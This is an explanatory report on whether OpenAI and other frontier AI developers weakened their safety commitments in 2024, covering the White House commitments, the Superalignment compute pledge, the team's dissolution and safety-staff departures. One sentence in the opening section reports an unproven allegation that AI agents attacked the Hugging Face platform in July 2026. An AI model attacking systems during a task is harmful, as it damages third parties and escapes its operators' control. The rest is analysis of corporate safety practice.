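# Did frontier AI developers loosen their safety commitments in 2024, before US policy changed?

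## What developers had promised, and when US policy changed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, most of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test their models, what they will spend on safety research, what they will disclose, and who can stop a release. President Joe Biden's administration encouraged these promises and added some reporting requirements. Donald Trump's administration, which took office in January 2025, shifted federal policy towards growth and competition.

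Anyone who thinks safety practice has worsened since then could easily blame that policy change. The stakes have also risen. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that AI agents running on those models attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. These allegations are unproven, and even if true, they would not show when the carelessness began.

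In 2024, while Biden's policy was still in force, OpenAI dissolved two safety teams, lost many of its safety researchers and announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control. If safety practice was already loosening then, 2025 policy may not explain everything that came later. How much it explains depends on the baseline, meaning the level and direction of safety practice before the policy changed.

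### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never signed.

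The official text is The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. On security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments concern public trust:

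- marking AI-generated audio and images;
- publishing reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models;
- giving priority to research on societal risks;
- building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are fairly specific. The red-teaming was to involve independent experts and to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The public reports were to include the company's safety evaluations. Other commitments are so vague that it is hard to say what would violate them. For example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without giving a number.

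Where the July 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the frontier at that time, which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead used the signing company's own most advanced model as the benchmark. Under the July wording, a company could release a cheaper or faster model roughly as strong as GPT-4 and argue that it had not promised to red-team it. The companies also did not promise a minimum testing time, a budget for safety research, freedom of speech for departing staff, or any particular form of ownership. Much of what alarmed OpenAI's critics in 2024 therefore falls outside these commitments.

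They also had no legal force. The law firm Jones Day described them as "non-binding" in *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and the official text sets no penalties and assigns no one to monitor compliance. The administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories on their public disclosures, consider the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

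The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation existed when Trump took office, and, as Wang and colleagues note, rescinding Biden's executive order did not undo the commitments. A company that dropped one of them in 2025 therefore could not claim that the change of policy had released it, though it could at most expect that the federal government would no longer object.

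### The computing pledge and the first safety frameworks

OpenAI made a separate and more measurable promise two weeks before the White House announcement. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, announced a team for controlling AI much smarter than people, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, but gave no yearly schedule. Read literally, the pledge covered a fifth of the compute, or processing power, that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none that it bought later. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received anything close to that amount.

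The other new kind of promise was the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own security and deployment measures, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching measures were ready. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, under which it would grade each model from low to critical on four risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if the grade, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the grade was high or lower.

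These frameworks required more of a company than the White House text did, because they tied a decision to a test result. They were also easier to change, because the company wrote the rule and could publish a new version whenever it liked. The company also ran the test and graded the result.

### OpenAI's board and the November 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's board was supposed to be the final safeguard. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, needing billions of dollars for computing power, it created a company under the nonprofit to take in investment. OpenAI (2019) called the design "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake,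 and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The company's operating agreement, as quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, put the duty to that mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending this arrangement.

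On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman regained his seat on it in March 2024.

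There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a committee of the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI commissioned the review, but Toner's later testimony is broadly consistent with it. Newsday reports her saying that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause. She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

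So the dismissal is poor evidence that OpenAI had cut its safety work by late 2023. It is better evidence of the limits of the board's oversight, because the directors had the formal power to remove Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out for even a week. In 2024, any check by the board depended on their successors, who in March declared their "full confidence" in him.

### When US policy changed

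Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

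Section 4.2 imposed these duties to report, but it did not require developers to pass any test before release, and it set no minimum for safety staff or testing time. Its repeal in 2025 could remove a source of scrutiny and the prospect of stricter rules, but not a federal safety standard for frontier models, because the order had not imposed one.

Developers had ample warning that the order might not last. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Trump had signalled on the campaign trail, soon after Biden signed the order, that he would scrap it. The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its platform, dated 8 July: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Convention delegates adopted the platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Trump won the election on 5 November.

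Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the revocation as item (ggg) among 78 rescissions, most of them unrelated to AI. Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress on 17 March in a letter printed with The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

On 23 January, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14179 (MBHB, *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed the new policy.

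The AI Action Plan that he commissioned in the same order appeared on 23 July 2025. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants. The lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that it is not formally binding. The administration also kept safety research on its agenda. The official summary, The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, includes investment in interpretability and control, an "AI evaluations ecosystem", and government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models.

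The change in federal rules could itself have influenced a developer's decision only after Biden's order was revoked on 20 January 2025. Before then, a developer could have acted only on the expectation that policy would change. In May 2024, that would have meant relying on the outcome of an undecided election while the order was still in force. After the election on 5 November 2024, a policy change was much easier to predict, so decisions made between then and the revocation are harder to classify.

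### Three meanings of loosening

"Loosening" can mean a broken promise, a weaker practice, or an old weakness that has only now been discovered. People often treat these as the same, but each requires different evidence.

Showing that a company broke a promise requires a dated text and conduct that falls short of it. Promises that a company formally weakens or withdraws also count. OpenAI's computing pledge is the clearest candidate from this period because it specified a number. But a company can break a promise without reducing its existing effort. If the Superalignment team never received the promised computing power, OpenAI failed to raise its effort to the level it had advertised, but it did not take away anything the team already had.

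A company's safety practice has weakened if it is worse than it was at an earlier date, whether or not the company had promised anything. Showing this requires two comparable measurements, such as how long safety testers had with one model and with its successor, and outsiders seldom have both. A company can also weaken its practice considerably without breaking a commitment, if the commitment was vague enough.

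Evidence of old weaknesses is most likely to mislead when it comes to light late. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. The headlines date from May 2026, but Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so the conduct happened before then. It therefore lowers the baseline from before US policy changed, although sorting the evidence by publication date would count it as loosening under Trump. It may not show a decline, since practice may never have been as careful as outsiders assumed.

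### The events of 2024

The table lists the main events of the year and what each might be evidence of. Several of the OpenAI entries fall within nine days in May, almost six months before the election. Only one, OpenAI's December plan, came after the election. Developers were also adding commitments in the same months.

| Date (2024) | Event | Possible evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | OpenAI's board closes its review of the dismissal; Altman rejoins the board | Weaker oversight |
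| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, after a test period that staff later criticise | Weaker practice |
| 14–17 May | Sutskever and Leike resign; OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | Weaker practice |
| 17 May | Press reports reveal exit agreements that bar former OpenAI staff from criticising the company | Old weakness newly disclosed |
| 21 May | Fortune reports that OpenAI never allocated the computing power it had pledged | Broken promise |
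| 21 May | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul | Commitment added |
| 8 July | Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order | Advance notice of the policy turn |
| 29 August | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models for testing | Commitment added |
| 23 October | News emerges that OpenAI is disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for AGI | Weaker practice |
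| 5 November | Trump wins the presidential election | Policy turn becomes likely |
| 27 December | OpenAI publishes its plan to end the nonprofit's control | Promise to be withdrawn |

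## OpenAI's computing pledge and the end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment is the only safety commitment in the 2024 record that includes a number. The company never specified who would receive the compute or when, so whether it broke the promise depends partly on how one reads the single sentence stating it.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

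OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The opening lines of the announcement tied this compute to the new Superalignment team, but further down the company called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. This gave OpenAI some basis for arguing later that it had never promised the compute to one team alone. A claim that any safety work would count would have been harder to defend, because the announcement distinguished the new research from existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer.

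Given the team's research plan, it could also make sense to spend much of the compute in the later years. The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at this research as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Before that, the team had to find ways for AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and ways to search a model's behaviour and inner workings for problems. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

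Few people seem to have understood the promise that way in 2023. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". This wording omits "to date", so a reader could easily think it included chips OpenAI had yet to buy.

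### What the team received

On 21 May 2024, four days after news broke that the Superalignment team no longer existed, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to the promised 20%. All of the half-dozen or so people who spoke to Kahn agreed on this.

According to these sources, the team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

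Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or, under OpenAI's exit contracts, their equity. OODA Loop also carries a team member's account that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, though this person may have been one of Kahn's sources. Two people made the complaint under their own names, but neither gave a figure. Leike did so when he resigned, and the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders said in written testimony to a Senate hearing in September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024).

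Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told the *New Yorker*, for an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, that the team actually had between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that belief, but the passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16* contains no denial of the 1–2% figure. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation on 6 April.

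Five of the people who spoke to Kahn said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at OpenAI, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources said he had no role in directing the team after that November. In their view, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

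Both accounts could be partly right, since a shortage can exist from the start and still get worse. If the five are right, the team had some compute and then lost ground, so OpenAI's practice weakened and it also broke a promise, whereas the dissenter's account implies at most a broken promise. Leike's complaint about "the past few months" fits the majority account better. But according to the New Yorker passage, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which fits the dissenter's account. thezvi concludes that Superalignment was "always fake", which seems too strong for a team that hired researchers and published work. Quarterly compute allocations would settle the question, but neither Kahn nor the quoted passage gives them.

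The sources blamed problems inside OpenAI, either a falling-out among its leaders or competition for scarce chips. Neither explanation depends on federal policy.

### How much compute was 20%?

If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the pledge covered 20. If its total compute then tripled every year, those 20 units would stay fixed but shrink from 20% of the total to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The tripling is an assumption, but it matches the growth that OpenAI's chief financial officer describes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026): 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

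One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows all three in units, assuming OpenAI's total stayed at its July level each year. The percentages are shares of that total.

| Year starting | OpenAI's total | 20 units throughout | 5 units a year | Back-loaded |
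|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1–2 (1–2%) |
| July 2024 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1–2 (0.3–0.7%) |
| July 2025 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1–2 (0.1–0.2%) |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 14–17 (0.5–0.6%) |
| Four years together | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

Holding 20 units throughout would have taken four times as much compute as either alternative, but no more than about 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years. The burden would have fallen mostly in the first year, when 20 units was a large part of OpenAI's compute. The Superalignment team existed only during that year.

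The decline was probably steeper than the table suggests, because Friar's gigawatts measure electrical power and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, 20 units out of an initial 100 would be 5% of the total after one year, 1.3% after two and 0.3% after three.

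It is also unclear what "secured" meant. Friar writes that securing compute takes commitments "made years in advance". If OpenAI's July 2023 figure included capacity it had contracted for but not yet received, the pledge covered more than a fifth of the chips then running, and the shortfall was larger.

If the promise meant 20 units throughout, OpenAI broke it. All of Kahn's sources said so, and the New Yorker's figure is at most about a tenth of the promised share.

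If the pledge meant 5 units a year, Kahn's report alone does not settle whether OpenAI kept it, because a team with 5 units would also have been far below 20. With steady tripling, OpenAI's total would have averaged about 160 units over the team's ten months. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% would then give the team between 1.6 and 3.2 units, mostly on old chips. So OpenAI fell short of this version too, unless other teams were doing enough superintelligence research to make up the difference.

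Excluding the chips that serve customers also makes little difference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running its products in 2025, and used a larger share for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If research took at least half of the compute while the team existed, 1–2% of the total was at most 2–4% of the research compute.

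A back-loaded schedule remains a possible defence. Under one, the team would have received about 1–2% in its first year, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest. Such a schedule would also suit the original research plan, which used compute heavily at the end. But there is little sign that OpenAI was following one. Executives who meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year could have told Leike to wait, but Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. On the strictest reading of its text, OpenAI has not yet broken the pledge, but it is hard to believe that its executives in 2024 intended to deliver the rest later.

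### How the promise changed in August 2024

In the summer of 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, asking whether it would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise, NDTV reported. On 1 August, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said the previous July.

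Altman's version omits the words "secured to date" from OpenAI's original pledge. This makes the promise sound larger, since it could now cover a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI owned or rented. His version also replaces superintelligence alignment with safety in general, which makes the promise much easier to keep. Content filters for ChatGPT would count towards the new version, but in its 2023 announcement OpenAI explicitly treated work on current products as separate. NDTV's account of the reply includes no figure for what OpenAI was spending.

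This rewording is better evidence of loosening than the pledge's literal text because it does not depend on any schedule. OpenAI publicly widened the purpose of a specific commitment within 13 months of making it, while Biden's executive order was still in force.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This does not fulfil the old pledge, which was to devote a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 to research on how to align superintelligence. The 20% reported in 2026 is an overhead on current work and goes to monitoring. It could, however, count towards the promise as Altman reworded it.

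### What the team produced, and how it ended

The team did get some research done. In December 2023 it released a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which, as Kahn describes it, a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future system too capable for people to check. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weak model. This was one of the problems OpenAI had set the team in July. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

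Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike followed within days. On 17 May, Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the dispute had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and urged its employees to treat their work with the gravity it demanded.

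As a leader of the team, Leike saw directly how OpenAI treated it. But he had just lost a long argument over resources, and most heads of research want more computing power than they have. His complaint about compute matches several other people's accounts, while his broader claim about safety culture is harder to check. Sutskever, the team's other leader, left with a more positive message, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

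OpenAI told the Superalignment team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. However one judges the compute pledge, this was a reduction, because by June 2024 OpenAI no longer had a group working solely on the alignment of superintelligence, as it had in April.

Altman first replied to Leike, "He's right we have a lot more to do," and promised to say more, Gulf News reported. In a longer statement later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, the approach they described put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", and argued that "empirical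 understanding can help inform the way forward".

That is a respectable view of how to do safety research, but OpenAI had said it created the team because existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. Testing the next model does not obviously solve that problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement lengthy but ultimately vague, and none of the passages Kahn quotes mentions the 20%.

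### Did OpenAI integrate the work?

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). There is a reasonable case for doing this, a possibility Holmes raised two weeks after the resignations in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The people who train new models can ignore a separate safety team, and by most accounts this one had little influence left. Researchers who work alongside the model builders may spot problems earlier and get their methods adopted more easily. OpenAI had also said from the beginning that it expected many teams to contribute.

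If OpenAI had really integrated the work, a senior person would probably have stayed responsible for it and most of the researchers would probably have continued it. The evidence on both points is discouraging. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024), which cites Wired. By late August he had left too, and Fortune (2024) named seven other safety researchers who had gone. They may have left for various reasons, and some of the 25 may have continued the same research elsewhere in the company.

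Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that staff from the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams could look for other jobs there, but that she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She left after OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team in late 2024, so her account is only indirect evidence about what happened to the Superalignment researchers that May.

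Spreading the team's work across the company also made OpenAI's computing pledge harder to check. While the team existed, its members could compare the computing power they received with what OpenAI had promised. Afterward, an outsider would have needed a full account of OpenAI's safety spending and a definition of what counted as safety work.

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor. That label seems generous. The team's purpose was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and it had seven employees when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026 and reassigned them. Later that year OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, CTech reported, citing the Financial Times. Both decisions came after US policy had changed and might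 well be attributed to it, but OpenAI had already broken up a dedicated safety team and dispersed its staff in May 2024.

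## Who left, and what they said

Other safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, both before and after Sutskever and Leike. William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team on 15 February because he had lost faith that the company would honour its safety commitments, according to Gary Marcus in *Scoop*. Two governance researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, left in April. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, The Decoder reported. Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe* quotes O'Keefe as saying he still pursued safe AGI, "but now in an independent role".

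At least seven people working on AGI safety left OpenAI between November 2023 and mid-May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. OpenAI fired one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which gives only one side of the dispute, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and they linked to an interview with Aschenbrenner.

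Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She shared their concerns and had others, including accountability, documentation and the effects of AI on inequality and the environment, according to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024).

More people left in the second half of the year. John Schulman, who had taken over the research on more powerful models, moved to Anthropic in August, NBC DFW reported. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, gave his reasons in an October post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher, left three weeks later, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

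| Left in 2024 | Person and role | Stated reason | Next step | Source for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | Lost faith that OpenAI would keep its safety commitments | None named | Marcus |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Lost trust in leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | The Decoder |
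| April | Cullen O'Keefe, governance researcher | To pursue safe AGI independently | Independent work | Gizmodo |
| 14 May | Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | Weak decision-making, accountability and transparency, among others | None named | Business Insider |
| Mid-May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | No criticism; confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | Founded Safe Superintelligence | His farewell post |
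| Mid-May | Jan Leike, head of alignment | Long disagreement over priorities | Anthropic | His posts on X |
| August | John Schulman, head of alignment science | To focus on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic | NBC DFW |
| 25 October | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI Readiness | Independence and freedom to publish | AI policy nonprofit | Brundage |
| November | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | Harder to trust that his work would benefit the world | None named | Transformer |
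| Late November | Rosie Campbell, AGI Readiness | No place at OpenAI to continue her policy research | A break | Her farewell message |

The table leaves out seven OpenAI researchers: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists them as gone by late August but doesn't give their individual reasons. The table also leaves out Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left in mid-November but announced it only in late January 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered his warning about the race to AGI. Adler left before Trump revoked Biden's order, but the news came a week after, so his exit could be mistaken for a consequence of the new policy.

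Ngo and Campbell also left after the November election, but both described problems that predated it. Ngo mentioned unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months". He also said his decision had "no single main driver", according to DatacenterDynamics. Campbell cited Brundage's departure and the end of their team.

### How many safety staff had gone?

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained, a loss of roughly half.

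Goldman does not explain how Kokotajlo arrived at the figures. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned of the later exits from outside, perhaps from the friends he said were still doing this work at OpenAI. The company did not respond before the article appeared, but a spokesperson said afterward that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial. In the statement Goldman quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's count or offer another.

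Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Saunders, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Krueger, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, another member of the Superalignment team, makes 16 by late August. Kokotajlo's implied figure of 14 is therefore plausible and may be low, depending on whether policy researchers count.

The starting figure of 30 is less certain. OpenAI reassigned about 25 people when it dissolved the Superalignment team, and at least five members had already left. Together they make about 30, without counting governance staff such as Kokotajlo. If the wider group had 35 to 40 people, 16 departures would be 40–46% of it. So his estimate of nearly half is reasonably accurate for the people working on long-term risks.

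Ordinary turnover probably explains only a small part of this. If OpenAI normally lost 15% of its staff a year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months. At 30% a year, it would lose about six. But these calculations assume departures are independent, and people often follow colleagues out. OpenAI had also dissolved the team that many of the group belonged to. The high number of exits suggests that something had gone wrong for this group, but doesn't show whether the cause was a change in safety practice, a dispute with management or a reorganisation.

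The count of departures also doesn't measure how much safety work OpenAI was doing overall. In May, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson later counted about 200 OpenAI employees in safety roles, according to *Safety's rounding error*, which notes that "safety role" was left undefined. Fourteen departures would be 47% of 30 people, 23% of 60 and 7% of 200. Safety staff might include both people who filter harmful answers from ChatGPT and people who study how to control superintelligence, but hiring more of the first group does not replace the second.

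Some prominent researchers would not regard the loss as serious. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun consider the AI safety community's fears for humanity overhyped. But she points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models. Losing them could therefore affect current products too.

Counting departures also misses people who stayed but changed jobs. In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. OpenAI said he would keep doing core safety work. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Without knowing how these people spent their time, it is hard to say how much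 of the research continued.

### The AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. He said his earlier policy research team had started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led the work on its first several system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes on a model's safety tests and limits.

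News reports of Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October often led with his statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. In the post announcing his departure, he adds that the world is not ready either, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. He distinguishes being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He does not say that OpenAI is off track, though he considers the remaining gaps large enough to occupy the rest of his career.

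He said he left because he wanted time for research he could not do at OpenAI, found its limits on publishing too restrictive, and wanted to be, and to seem, less biased when he spoke about AI policy. He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do, having already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work, called recent additions to its board steps in the right direction, and said he was excited to see the company "ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". Departing managers have reasons to be polite, but his post does not read as a protest against falling safety standards.

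Brundage's team was broken up when he left. Its economic research group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage does not say who decided this or why, and the team may have made little sense without him. Even so, OpenAI had done the same thing five months earlier, when it dissolved the Superalignment team after a leader's exit and dispersed its staff.

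OpenAI spread its safety staff across other teams, and Google and Meta had done something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics say a dedicated team is better placed to secure resources and influence decisions. AGI Readiness had unusually direct influence because Brundage's job was to advise the executives and the board. Its researchers would not automatically keep that access if they moved to other teams.

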